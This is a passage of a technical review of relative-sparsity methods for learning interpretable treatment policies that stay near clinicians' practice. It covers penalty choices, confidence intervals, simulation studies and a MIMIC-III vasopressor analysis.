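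Weisenthal and colleagues prefer L1 because it also shrinks the changes it allows. In most uses of the Lasso, this shrinkage is unwanted because it biases estimates towards zero. Here it pulls the suggested policy towards the clinicians' own, which is one of the aims. The L0 penalty for changing a coefficient is the same however large the change, so once a coefficient changes, it grows without limit. The table applies both penalties to the ten-patient example, in which the behavioural coefficient is −1.39.

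| Penalty | Share treated | Coefficient | Estimated value (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.5 | 95% | 2.89 | 65.5 |
| L1, λ = 1 | 89% | 2.06 | 64.9 |
| L1, λ = 2 | 72% | 0.96 | 63.2 |
| L1, λ = 2.5 | 20% | −1.39 | 58.0 |
| L0, λ below 8 | approaches 100% | no finite value | approaches 66 |
| L0, λ above 8 | 20% | −1.39 | 58.0 |

An L0 penalty could thus produce a policy that changes only one coefficient but treats every patient on one side of a threshold and nobody on the other. Such a policy would be easy to describe but far from current practice.

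The L1 results do not move smoothly back to current care either. As λ rises, the share treated falls gradually to 66% and then drops to 20% at a λ of about 2.24. This happens because the logistic curve is S-shaped. Starting from a probability of 0.2, equal steps in the coefficient change the probability slowly at first and then faster, so a large move can be worthwhile when a small one is not. At λ = 2, the first small step raises the estimated value by 1.6 per unit and the penalty by 2 per unit, but moving the coefficient all the way to 0.96 raises the value by 5.2 and the penalty by 4.7. With the same data and λ, a routine that starts at b and takes small uphill steps would stay at 20%, while one that searched more widely would find 72%. L1 shrinkage therefore keeps the coefficients finite but does not guarantee a modest change.

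### One changed coefficient, many changed treatments

Changing only a few coefficients can also change treatment for many patients. For example, suppose a rule uses two scaled characteristics, the first measured from its average. The behavioural policy has b = (−0.5, 0.3) and the suggested policy has β = (0, 0.3), so only the first coefficient has changed. The table gives the probability of treatment for five patients with the same value of the second characteristic.

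| Patient's characteristics | Behavioural policy | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, 1) | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| (0, 1) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| (3, 1) | 0.23 | 0.57 |

For patient (−1, 1), the behavioural score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. For patient (1, 1), the score is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 and the probability is 0.45. The suggested policy ignores the first characteristic, so both patients have a score of 0.3 and a probability of 0.57. Only patients who are exactly average on the first characteristic keep their old probability. Those below average become less likely to get the drug and those above average more likely, with the largest changes for patients furthest from the average.

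A clinician who hears only that the "emphasis" on one characteristic has changed, as Statistics Views puts it, might not realise that care changes for nearly everyone.

Averages can also hide the change. If half of a hospital's patients resemble (−1, 1) and half resemble (1, 1), the share treated rises only from 57.0% to 57.4%. Weisenthal and colleagues plot the average probability of treatment under each policy to show how close the policies are, and these two would look almost identical on such a plot. The KL divergence between them is about 0.03. It is positive wherever the probabilities differ, so opposite changes cannot cancel. A histogram of each patient's change in probability would show more than either the average or the KL divergence.

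A changed coefficient is also weak evidence that the corresponding characteristic matters most for the treatment effect. When several characteristics are strongly correlated, the Lasso tends to change the coefficient of only one, and it might change a different one in a slightly different sample. Most patients could receive the same treatment under either policy, but the two policies would need quite different explanations.

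### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Analysts usually choose a Lasso's penalty weight by testing how well the model predicts new data. That approach would not suit relative sparsity, which accepts some loss of value in exchange for a rule that is easier to explain. Weisenthal and colleagues instead use three numbers: a minimum acceptable value V_min, a target number of changed coefficients C, and a tolerance Δ, below which a difference does not count as a change. They take the largest λ for which

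- the estimated value of the suggested policy is at least V_min;
- no more than C coefficients differ from their behavioural counterparts by more than Δ.

The tolerance is useful because numerical searches rarely return exactly b, and a difference of 0.001 in a scaled coefficient has no practical meaning. Among the policies that are good enough, the one with the largest λ is the sparsest and usually the closest to current care.

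The invented figures below show how the rule works when the behavioural policy has an estimated value of 62 mmHg and Δ is 0.05.

| λ | Estimated value (mmHg) | Coefficients changed by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 62.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 63.9 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 64.8 | 7 |

If V_min is 63 and C is 2, the rule selects λ = 1, which changes one coefficient. If V_min is 63.5 instead, no λ in the table qualifies, because reaching that value takes three changes. The number of changes generally falls as λ rises, so C rarely affects which λ the rule selects and is mainly useful for showing when the two requirements conflict.

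An analyst cannot get any of the three numbers from the records. Clinicians have to decide what gain in blood pressure would justify a change of practice, how many differences they could remember and explain to a patient, and how small a difference must be for them to disregard it. The analyst can show them what they would lose with each choice, but has no statistical basis for choosing for them.

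In later work on inference, Weisenthal and colleagues use a simpler rule without C or Δ. They set V_min at one standard error above the estimated value of the behavioural policy and again take the largest λ that reaches it. The calculation is then automatic, but they warn that the standard error is not suitable as a general threshold because it shrinks as the sample grows. If final blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the required gain is 0.5 mmHg with 400 patients but only 0.05 mmHg with 40,000, which is too small for a clinician to notice. As alternatives, they suggest the standard deviation of the behavioural value or a percentage increase.

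The threshold is also a lenient test of benefit. It uses the standard error of the behavioural policy's value, for which every importance weight equals 1, but the suggested policy's value is usually more uncertain. The comparison also uses the same training records that the search used to raise the estimate, which tends to make the new policy look better than it is. Weisenthal and colleagues also estimate the value on separate test records, which gives a fairer figure to show a clinician.

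### Adding a KL penalty

The 2023 method produces a policy but no confidence intervals for its coefficients. Any λ above zero keeps the coefficients finite, because the penalty grows without limit as they grow, while the value cannot exceed the largest possible reward. But in the standard theory for the Lasso, the penalty shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so that the estimates converge to the best unpenalised coefficients. Here those coefficients are infinite, so the estimates have no finite limit.

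Weisenthal and colleagues therefore replace the value with the KL-penalised value, which has a finite maximum, and apply relative sparsity to that. The new objective is

(estimated value of β) − γ × (KL divergence between the behavioural and suggested policies) − λ × Σ w_k |β_k − b_k|,

where Σ means the sum over all the characteristics and w_k is a separate weight for each. In 2023 the L1 penalty had to keep the policy close to current care and also select which coefficients to change. In the combined objective, the KL penalty keeps the policy close, and Weisenthal and colleagues intend the L1 penalty to do little beyond selection.

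The KL term can also remove the jump in the ten-patient example. With γ = 6 and all w_k equal to 1, the best policy treats 60% of patients when λ = 0, 40% when λ = 1.2, 30% when λ = 1.5, and 20% once λ reaches 1.6. The share treated falls smoothly to the clinicians' level, so an analyst can find a policy with a modest change by raising λ gradually. A smaller γ might not prevent the jump.

The main argument against L0 is much weaker with a KL penalty, which stops a selected coefficient from growing without limit. With nine characteristics, an analyst could fit the KL-penalised policy for all 512 subsets and show clinicians the best policy with one change, the best with two, and so on. L1 remains more practical when a rule has dozens of characteristics.

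### Weights that adapt to the size of the change

The weights w_k come from the adaptive Lasso, which the statistician Hui Zou introduced in 2006. The analyst first maximises the KL-penalised value without any sparsity penalty, which gives pilot coefficients. The weight for each characteristic is then

w_k = 1 / |pilot β_k − b_k|^δ.

The less a coefficient moved in the pilot fit, the larger its weight and the more it tends to return to its behavioural value. Coefficients that moved a lot can stay near their pilot values. Suppose the pilot differences are 0.5 for blood pressure and 0.05 for platelet count. With δ = 1 the weights are 2 and 20, so the penalty per unit of change is ten times larger for platelet count. With δ = 2 the weights are 4 and 400, a ratio of 100, and with δ = 0.5 the ratio is only about three. As δ approaches zero, all the weights approach 1 and the penalty approaches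 the unweighted version.

A larger δ should separate real changes from noise more sharply, but it also magnifies errors in the pilot fit. If the pilot estimate for an important characteristic falls near b, its weight becomes very large and the search will probably miss the change. Weisenthal and colleagues note that the adaptive Lasso can behave unpredictably in samples of realistic size, and they recommend trying a few values of δ on training data, as Zou did with 0.5, 1 and 2.

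### Selecting on one half of the records

Choosing a coefficient because it looks different from b, then reporting only its confidence interval from the same records, would exaggerate the evidence. If none of nine coefficients truly differed from b and their estimates were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one 95% confidence interval suggested a difference.

Weisenthal and colleagues avoid this by splitting the patients into two halves. They use the first half only for selection and divide it again into training and test records. On the training records they fit b and the pilot coefficients, then maximise the combined objective for three values of γ, three of δ and ten of λ, 90 fits in all. They plot the coefficients, the average probability of treatment and the estimated value against λ. They use these plots, which they call selection diagrams, to choose a γ and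 δ that give reasonably stable estimates. The rule based on V_min then gives λ, which determines which coefficients to change.

On the second half they estimate b again and fix every unselected coefficient at its new behavioural estimate. They then fit the selected coefficients by maximising the KL-penalised value, without the sparsity penalty, and calculate confidence intervals for them. They did not use the second half for selection, so a coefficient that looked promising only by chance in the first half has no advantage in the second.

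In ordinary sample splitting, an analyst deletes the unselected variables. Here they stay in the suggested policy, with coefficients estimated from the behavioural policy. If the estimated lactate coefficient is slightly too high, it distorts both the behavioural policy in the denominator of each importance weight and the suggested policy in the numerator. The confidence intervals have to account for both effects, which makes the derivation considerably more complicated.

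Because the data are split, only a quarter of the patients contribute to the training fits that determine the selection, and half contribute to the final interval. A different random split might also select a different coefficient, and the final interval does not account for this. Weisenthal and colleagues suggest repeated resampling as a future improvement.

### When the confidence intervals hold

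The main theorem concerns the coefficients that maximise the KL-penalised value. As the number of patients n grows, the estimated coefficients converge to their true targets. The estimation error multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution centred on zero, so an approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ/√n, and four times as many patients make it half as wide. For a single coefficient,

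σ² = average of (z_i + X·q_i)² / H².

Here z_i is patient i's contribution to the slope of the objective at its peak, and q_i is the patient's contribution to the error in b. X measures how strongly an error in b shifts the slope, and H measures how sharply the objective curves at its peak. If the peak is nearly flat, many coefficient values give almost the same objective, and the interval is wide. The KL penalty usually narrows the interval by making the peak sharper.

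The theorem requires the four causal assumptions behind any importance-weighted value, including positivity and no unmeasured confounding. It also requires that

- the logistic model of clinicians' decisions is correct, with decisions depending only on the patient's current recorded state and in the same way at every stage;
- the characteristics and the reward stay within finite limits;
- the objective changes smoothly and has a single highest point, where it curves downwards in every direction.

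Blood pressure and laboratory readings have natural limits, so the second condition is easy to accept, although an infinite penalty for death would violate it. The first is harder to believe, since doctors often consider how a patient has responded over the past hours. The highest point may not be unique either. If giving a drug first and withholding it later has the same value as the reverse, two different policies may be equally good. Weisenthal and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a single highest point might be too restrictive.

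A second theorem covers the combined objective with the sparsity penalty. In large samples, coefficients that truly differ from b behave almost as if there were no penalty, while the rest follow the estimates of b. This requires the penalty to be weak enough to leave real changes alone and strong enough, after multiplication by the adaptive weights, to suppress the others. If the objective is a sum over all n patients and λₙ multiplies the penalty, the two conditions are that λₙ/√n goes to zero and λₙ × n^((δ−1)/2) goes to infinity. For δ = 1, λₙ = n^(1/4) satisfies both.

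These conditions do not closely match how an analyst would use the method. Almost every recorded characteristic is probably at least slightly related to who benefits from treatment, so few coefficients would equal b exactly. With enough patients, a penalty that met the conditions would therefore allow nearly all the coefficients to change. The rule based on V_min also may not produce such a penalty. As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks and the rule tends towards a fixed λ per patient, whereas the theorem requires λ per patient to shrink to zero. The final intervals avoid this problem because they come from the second half of the data, where there is no sparsity penalty and only the first theorem applies.

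An interval for a coefficient also does not show that patients would do better under the new rule, or directly test whether that rule differs from the old one. Weisenthal and colleagues report separate intervals for β_k and b_k, but both estimates come from the same patients and may be correlated. An interval for β_k − b_k would test for a difference more directly.

### Better uncertainty bands for the selection diagrams

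The shaded bands in the selection diagrams show how uncertain each coefficient is at each λ. In the February 2026 revision of their work on inference, Weisenthal and colleagues calculated the bands with the formula from the first theorem, which ignores the sparsity penalty. That is reasonable when λ is small. But when λ is large enough to return a coefficient to b, the bands could remain wide even though the coefficient is only as uncertain as the estimate of b, which is usually quite precise.

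*An adaptive variance estimator for relative sparsity* (Weisenthal, 2026) corrected this in May with a formula from the second theorem. At each λ, the formula separates the changed coefficients from those the penalty has returned to b. For the unchanged coefficients, it uses the uncertainty of the behavioural estimates. For the changed ones, it uses the curvature of the objective with respect to those coefficients alone and includes the error carried over from the unchanged ones. The new bands are better controlled near the behavioural values in both simulated and hospital data, and in the simulations the improvement is clearest when γ is small.

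The correction does not alter the estimated policies, the uncertainty of their values or the procedure for splitting the records. It can still affect which policy is chosen, because analysts look at the bands when they choose γ and δ. Bands that exaggerate the uncertainty could lead them to choose a larger γ than they need, and so a policy closer to current care. The new formula treats the list of changed coefficients at each λ as given, so it does not show how easily that list might have been different. Weisenthal recommends plotting the coefficients over a fine grid of λ values, which at least lets analysts see where the selection changes.

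### The target depends on γ

Because Weisenthal and colleagues make the KL-penalised policy the target, changing γ changes the correct answer, however many patients there are. In one of their simulations, the clinicians' coefficient for the second of two characteristics is 0.2, and the coefficient that maximises the value without the penalty is minus infinity. The target is −6.33 at γ = 0.01, −0.13 at γ = 3 and 0.03 at γ = 6. A higher reading therefore makes treatment slightly less likely at γ = 3 but slightly more likely at γ = 6. With enough data, two analysts who chose these last two values would report confidence intervals that did not overlap, even though each interval could contain its own target.

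Which coefficients truly differ from b can also depend on γ. Weisenthal and colleagues advise choosing γ by how stable the estimates look in the training data, and consider a slightly smaller γ reasonable in the second half, where there are more patients and fewer free coefficients. The analyst makes these choices without looking at the second half, so the interval is still valid for the γ the analyst finally uses. But statistical stability is a poor guide to how far a hospital should depart from current practice. A clinician who sees a coefficient of −0.13 needs to know that it was estimated at γ = 3, and would learn more from estimates at several values of γ side by side.

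## Tests on simulated patients

In a simulation, researchers write the equations that link treatment to outcome, so they know which coefficients should change and what a policy's true value is. Hospital records don't contain this information. However, a method may do well in simulation only because the simulated patients fit its assumptions.

### Which coefficients the method changes

Weisenthal and colleagues tested their 2023 method on 500 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 patients and nine characteristics. Only two of the characteristics matter, blood pressure and another that could be, for example, heart rate. All nine average 45, and patients with high blood pressure also tend to have a high heart rate (a correlation of one third). Treatment raises final pressure by

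0.7 × starting blood pressure + 0.1 × heart rate,

or 36 mmHg for an average patient.

The average final pressure was 67.60 mmHg under the behavioural policy and 74.12 under the suggested one. Treating everyone would give about 81, which is practically the maximum, because the drug would lower pressure in only about one patient in 400. The suggested policy achieved about half of the possible gain, mainly by treating more people. The simulated clinicians treat about 61% of patients, and reaching 74.12 by changing only the blood pressure coefficient requires treating a little over three quarters. The simulation is therefore a weak test of the method's ability to identify which patients to treat.

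This simulation is a better test of selection. The method changed the coefficient for blood pressure in 97% of the datasets, the one for heart rate in 27%, and each of the seven irrelevant ones in 10 to 12%. More than half of the runs changed exactly one coefficient, which was the target. But the average run changed 0.75 irrelevant coefficients. Excluding blood pressure, about three in four changes were to characteristics with no effect on the outcome. A doctor who hears that a new rule differs on blood pressure and one other characteristic should therefore be much more sceptical about the other one.

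The method usually misses heart rate for three reasons. Heart rate's effect is only a seventh as strong as blood pressure's. The two are also correlated, so a larger coefficient for blood pressure directs more treatment to patients with a high heart rate as well. Finally, Weisenthal and colleagues chose λ to give a value at least two standard errors above the behavioural policy's while changing about one coefficient. If changing the blood pressure coefficient alone achieves that value, their rule tends to select a λ that leaves the heart rate coefficient unchanged. Many of the misses are therefore intended, because the rule is meant to keep the explanation short.

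The changes to irrelevant coefficients probably have a different cause, the lack of a constant term in the simulated rule. Without one, the rule can treat more patients overall only by raising a coefficient. Raising any of the nine coefficients works, because all the characteristics are positive for nearly everyone. At the clinicians' coefficients, the value rises by about 23.7 mmHg per unit increase in the coefficient for blood pressure, 22.8 for heart rate and 21.3 for each irrelevant characteristic. These differences are small enough that chance could affect which coefficients are selected, particularly between heart rate and the irrelevant characteristics. A rule with a constant term could raise treatment for everyone without changing any of these coefficients, which might make the selection more accurate.

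### Tighter intervals around a different target

For their work on inference, Weisenthal and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients, each with two characteristics and two treatment decisions, and used half of the patients for the final confidence intervals. The reward for treating a patient is the negative of the second characteristic, and the reward for not treating is zero. The best policy therefore treats only patients whose second characteristic is negative. The simulated clinicians are slightly more likely to treat when the second characteristic is higher, with a coefficient of 0.2.

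The table gives the results for that coefficient over 500 repetitions. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the target. The last column, calculated from the simulation's equations, is the average reward at the first decision if clinicians used the target coefficient. That average is −0.05 under the clinicians' own policy and 0.40 under the best possible policy.

| γ | Target coefficient | Coverage | Interval length | Reward at first decision |
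|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −6.33 | 0.98 | 2.82 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.13 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

The intervals work about as well as the theory predicts. At γ = 0.01 the formula overstated the standard error by 18%, which made the intervals too wide and the coverage too high. At γ = 6 it understated the standard error by 6%. With 500 repetitions, the estimated coverage has a standard error of about 0.01, so a coverage of 0.93 is only a borderline shortfall.

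The coefficient being estimated depends on γ, so a stronger penalty gives a narrower interval around a different coefficient. Raising γ from 0.01 to 3 makes the interval ten times shorter but loses most of the available reward. Raising it to 6 shortens the interval by only another 7%. An analyst who chose γ only by the interval's width would pick 6 and get a policy that still favors the clinicians' choices.

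Even at γ = 3, 500 patients are barely enough to establish the direction. In the one dataset that Weisenthal and colleagues report in detail, the estimate of the suggested coefficient was −0.129 (interval −0.261 to 0.003), while the clinicians' coefficient was 0.189 (interval 0.066 to 0.312). The suggested coefficient is evidently lower than the clinicians', but it could still be zero. The coverage figures also apply only if the method has selected the second characteristic, so they do not reflect the risk of selecting the wrong one.

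The new variance formula that Weisenthal tried on this simulation does not affect the coverage figures in the table. The only evidence so far that it improves the bands in the selection diagrams is visual, because Weisenthal did not count how often the new bands contain the target.

### Staying near the data in simulated intensive care

In a closed-loop simulator, each treatment changes the patient's later condition, and the policy must respond to that change. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds such simulators from the records of intensive care patients with sepsis. Each simulator represents one patient and tracks six measurements, including oxygen saturation and lactate, using simple physiological equations corrected by a neural network. In the tests of offline methods, a policy sets oxygen, vasopressor dose and fluids 20 times over 96 hours. The main outcome is a version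 of the SOFA score, which adds up the severity of failure in several organ systems, so lower is better.

The offline data did not come from clinicians. Wang and colleagues used a version of TRPO with safety constraints to train a separate policy on each patient's simulator. They then recorded five runs of that policy, with small random changes to the doses. Three methods learned from the recordings alone:

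- a deep Q-network (DQN), which picks the treatment with the highest estimated Q-value and has no safeguard against untried treatments;
- conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimates for treatments outside the data;
- guarded CQL, which also penalises combinations of condition and treatment far from the centre of the data.

The table shows the average final SOFA score for ten test patients. The policies that produced the data finished at 5.16.

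| Method | Trained on the patient's own recordings | Trained on ten similar patients | Trained on 100 other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7.81 | 7.74 | 9.34 |
| CQL | 6.55 | 7.57 | 6.98 |
| Guarded CQL | 5.82 | 7.00 | 7.06 |

Staying near the data helped. When the methods learned from a patient's own recordings, guarded CQL stayed closest to the recorded combinations of condition and treatment and did best, while DQN strayed furthest and did worst. The order was the same in a second experiment with 15 test patients, where DQN scored 9.72, CQL 8.65 and guarded CQL 7.73 (lower is better). When the methods learned from 100 other patients, the extra guard made no clear difference, though both versions of CQL still did much better than DQN. Scores typically varied by about a point or more between patients, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

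None of the three methods improved on the policies that produced the data. Those policies had been trained on the same simulators that Wang and colleagues used for the test, so staying near them was almost bound to help. Clinicians cannot train on a patient in this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that untried treatments can look better than they are, but it provides little evidence about how closely a new policy should follow clinicians' habits.

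These simulators are particularly unreliable for evaluating vasopressors. Blood pressure is not among the six measurements. In the physiological equations, the drug raises lactate and reduces urine output, and a higher dose also raises the SOFA score directly. Unless the neural network adds a benefit from the drug, a policy does best by withholding it.

Wang and colleagues built a second set of simulators from synthetic records of acute low blood pressure, with a target range of 65 to 80 mmHg. Guarded CQL trained on a patient's own recordings kept pressure at or above 65 mmHg for 86.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a policy trained directly on the simulator with the constrained version of TRPO. The figure for guarded CQL fell to 65.1% when it was trained on other patients' recordings. They report no results for DQN or ordinary CQL in this setting, so it is unclear whether staying near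 the data explains guarded CQL's better result.

### When the reward is wrong

One argument for staying close to clinicians' decisions is that clinicians account for harms the reward omits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested a version of this argument in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. An algorithm chose insulin doses to maximise a reward that prioritised saving money on insulin. The researchers separately recorded the true reward, a standard measure of the patient's health risk. The reference policy imitated a dosing controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. The algorithm could practise on the simulator as it learned, so the experiment separates the effect of a wrong reward from the problem of limited records.

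Laidlaw and colleagues compared two kinds of penalty. One measures how far a policy's dose probabilities in a given condition differ from the reference policy's, as the KL penalties for treatment policies do. The other compares how often patients end up in each combination of condition and dose under the two policies, a quantity called the occupancy measure. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

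| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on doses | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on doses | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, optimising for cheap insulin was disastrous for the patient. Penalising changes in dose prevented this but did not improve on the reference policy. Penalising changes in occupancy achieved most of the possible improvement, even though the algorithm was still maximising the wrong reward. Whether the penalty compared doses or occupancy mattered much more than whether it used KL or chi-squared.

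The difference arises because small changes accumulate. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy at every decision, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on doses stays small, while a penalty on occupancy grows as unusual glucose levels become common. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a broad class of penalties based only on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, cannot guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

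The penalty on occupancy was not easy to tune, however. The figures in the table are for the best weight of each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. An analyst with hospital records could not do that. Of the 14 weights they tried for the KL penalty on occupancy, only three beat the reference policy, and one of the largest gave −127.3. An exact penalty that strong should return the reference policy, so the poor result probably comes from the neural network that approximates the divergence. None of the 14 weights for the KL penalty on doses beat the reference policy.

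The KL penalty in relative sparsity compares treatment probabilities and averages over the conditions that patients reached under their clinicians' care, so it does not account for unusual conditions that the new policy might lead to. This hardly matters for a single decision, because a penalty on treatment probabilities is then equivalent to one on occupancy. Small changes have little room to accumulate over two decisions, but the glucose result is a serious warning for treatments that clinicians adjust over several days. Switching to an occupancy penalty would not be simple, since the analyst would have to estimate from old records which conditions the new policy would produce.

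### What the designs leave out

Both relative sparsity simulations use a correctly specified behavioural model. The simulated clinicians follow a logistic rule, and the analyst fits a logistic rule that uses the same patient characteristics. The simulations therefore do not test the method on clinicians who follow another kind of rule. They also contain no unmeasured confounding, because the clinicians base their decisions only on characteristics in the data.

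Importance weighting is also unusually easy in these simulations. In the simulation with nine characteristics, the clinicians' probability of treatment is between about 45% and 75% for 95% of patients. In the other, it is between about 33% and 67% at the first decision. Few patients therefore get a large weight, and results from hospital records may be much less stable.

The glucose experiment cannot have unmeasured confounding, because the algorithm learns from its own trials and not from anyone's past decisions. The sepsis simulators introduce some when a method learns from several patients at once. A different policy produced each patient's data, and each patient responds differently to treatment, so the patient's identity affects both the doses and the outcome, but the method is not given that identity. This confounding may be one reason most of the policies trained on other patients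 did worse, although differences in how patients respond could explain it without any confounding. Wang and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations. To measure the harm from a hidden factor, researchers have to build one into the simulation at a known strength, as some developers of methods for safe policy improvement have done.

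## Patient records: vasopressors for low blood pressure

Researchers have so far tried relative sparsity on one hospital problem, the vasopressor decision. Weisenthal and colleagues first analysed this problem as a single decision. In their work on inference, they extended the analysis to two consecutive decisions and calculated a confidence interval for the one coefficient that changed.

### The patients and the decision

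Low blood pressure can deprive organs of blood, so sepsis guidelines recommend vasopressors to keep mean arterial pressure (MAP) from falling below 65 mmHg. As *Hypotension in ICU Patients Receiving Vasopressor Therapy* explains, the case for treating very low pressure rests largely on experiments with healthy animals, whose brains could no longer regulate their own blood supply below that level. Too much vasopressor is also harmful, so clinicians have to keep adjusting the dose.

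The records come from MIMIC-III, a free database that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (2016). It contains vital signs, medications, laboratory results, fluid balance, diagnostic codes and clinicians' notes. According to *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*, it covers about 46,000 patients admitted to critical care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The behavioural policy therefore describes how one hospital practised at least 14 years ago, so a suggested policy that stays close to it may differ from care today.

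A patient enters the analysis when mean arterial pressure (MAP) falls below 60 mmHg in the medical intensive care unit. Weisenthal and colleagues found 4,715 such patients and excluded seven. They divide time into 15-minute windows. The last readings in the first window describe the patient's condition, the treatment is any vasopressor given in the next window, and the reward is MAP at the end of that window. In their example, a patient enters with a MAP of 58 mmHg, the policy bases its decision on a later reading of 48, and the reward is the final reading of 53.

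The policy uses nine characteristics: MAP, heart rate, urine output, lactate, creatinine, platelet count, bilirubin (a marker of liver function), the proportion of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and the Glasgow coma scale, which is higher for more alert patients. Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez used the same characteristics and the same cutoff of 60 mmHg in 2020.

The analysis simplifies the clinical decision by counting any vasopressor at any dose as treatment, so the policy can recommend starting the drug but not how much to give. Weisenthal and colleagues fill in missing readings with the patient's last available value or a median. Laboratories do not measure bilirubin or creatinine every 15 minutes, so many of the values behind a decision are probably hours old.

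### The single-decision result

Averaged over 100 random splits of the records, final MAP was 57.46 mmHg under recorded care and 59.89 mmHg under the suggested policy. The estimated gain of 2.43 mmHg came from changing only the coefficient for MAP.

In the behavioural policy, the MAP coefficient is negative, so patients with lower pressure are more likely to get the drug. Surprisingly, the best policy without a penalty treats practically everyone and gives the highest probabilities to patients with the highest pressure. The penalised policy is between the two, with a MAP coefficient near zero. Under it, patients at 42 and 58 mmHg whose other readings matched would have almost the same chance of treatment, which most clinicians would want justified.

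The estimated gain is also modest, since the average of 59.89 is still below the guideline's 65. Averaging over 100 splits makes the result less dependent on how the patients are divided, but every split draws on the same records and would share any bias in them. Statistics Views overstates the finding when it reports that the new model "improves final blood pressure readings", because no clinician has used the model to treat a patient.

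### Two decisions and a confidence interval

The later analysis covers the first 45 minutes after MAP falls below 60, with decisions after 15 and 30 minutes. The reward is the sum of the MAP readings at the end of the second and third 15-minute windows. Weisenthal and colleagues stopped at two decisions because early treatment matters most and a longer analysis would lose more patients to death or discharge.

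Their paper gives inconsistent patient counts. It reports a total of 11,715, but the training, test and inference groups contain 1,176, 1,176 and 2,352 patients, which add up to 4,704. That is 11 fewer than the 4,715 in the earlier cohort, and the paper says in one place that 11 patients were excluded because they left the unit too early, but in another that 39 were excluded. The total of 11,715 is probably a mistake, but the confidence intervals depend only on the 2,352 patients in the inference group.

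The selection step again chose MAP alone. The table gives the coefficients from the inference half, where γ was 25. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of treatment when its variable increases by one standard deviation.

| Characteristic | Clinicians' coefficient (95% interval) | Suggested coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | −0.070 (−0.159 to 0.019) | 0.132 (−0.136 to 0.400) |
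| Heart rate | 0.052 (−0.069 to 0.173) | unchanged |
| Urine output | −0.300 (−0.478 to −0.122) | unchanged |
| Lactate | 0.426 (0.307 to 0.546) | unchanged |
| Glasgow coma scale | −0.585 (−0.679 to −0.490) | unchanged |
| Creatinine | 0.186 (0.080 to 0.293) | unchanged |
| Inspired oxygen | 0.118 (−0.004 to 0.241) | unchanged |
| Bilirubin | 0.033 (−0.065 to 0.131) | unchanged |
| Platelet count | −0.055 (−0.176 to 0.065) | unchanged |

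In this model, clinicians were more likely to treat patients who were less alert, had high lactate or produced little urine. An increase of one standard deviation in lactate multiplies the odds of treatment by 1.53. The same increase in MAP multiplies them by 0.93, with an interval that includes 1, meaning no association. In Prasad and colleagues' emergency department, by contrast, how low the blood pressure was helped to predict who got a vasopressor, while lactate and creatinine did not enter the model. Their patients all had sepsis and were at an earlier stage of care, which may explain the difference.

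The suggested MAP coefficient is positive, but its interval is three times as wide as the clinicians' and includes both zero and the clinicians' estimate of −0.070. The two intervals overlap between −0.136 and 0.019, though this does not rule out a real difference. The estimated difference is 0.202, and if the two estimates were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.48. The estimates would need a correlation above about 0.8 for that interval to exclude zero. The records are therefore not firm evidence that the best penalised policy uses MAP differently from the clinicians, let alone that the sign should change.

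If the estimate stayed at 0.132, Weisenthal and colleagues would need about 9,700 patients in the inference half, four times as many as they had, for the interval to exclude zero. The interval also applies only to the target at γ = 25.

In May 2026, Weisenthal tried out the new variance formula on the same problem, and MAP was again the selected characteristic. All three analyses use essentially the same patients, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

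### When the second decision continues the first

Adding a second decision creates a problem absent from the single-decision analysis. Clinicians usually give vasopressors as an infusion lasting hours or days, so a patient who receives the drug in one window will probably still be receiving it in the next. But in the model, each decision depends only on the nine current characteristics, which do not include whether the drug is already running.

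Suppose clinicians start the drug in 20% of similar patients and continue it in 90% of those. The probability of treatment in both windows is then 18%. If the readings stay about the same and the model assigns a 20% probability of treatment in each window, the model's probability for both windows is only 4%. Patients treated in both windows would get importance weights 4.5 times too large, before division by the sum of the weights. The calibration curve cannot reveal this error, because Weisenthal and colleagues treat the two decisions as independent observations when they draw it. Adding an indicator for a running infusion to the characteristics would be a simple remedy.

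They also assume that a drug given in one window does not affect MAP at the end of the next, because norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, wears off quickly. They concede that this is "perhaps overly simplified".

### More treatment for everyone

The new policy uses blood pressure differently and also treats more people. Weisenthal and colleagues do not subtract the average from each characteristic, and the rule they state has no constant term, as in their simulation with nine characteristics. A higher MAP coefficient therefore raises every patient's probability of treatment.

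The size of the increase depends on the standard deviation of MAP. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 10 mmHg and applies the change from −0.070 to 0.132 to patients whom clinicians would treat 20% of the time.

| MAP at the decision (mmHg) | Odds of treatment multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 60 | 3.4 | 46% |
| 70 | 4.1 | 51% |

Most of the change is an increase in treatment at every blood pressure. The preference for higher pressures is a smaller, additional effect.

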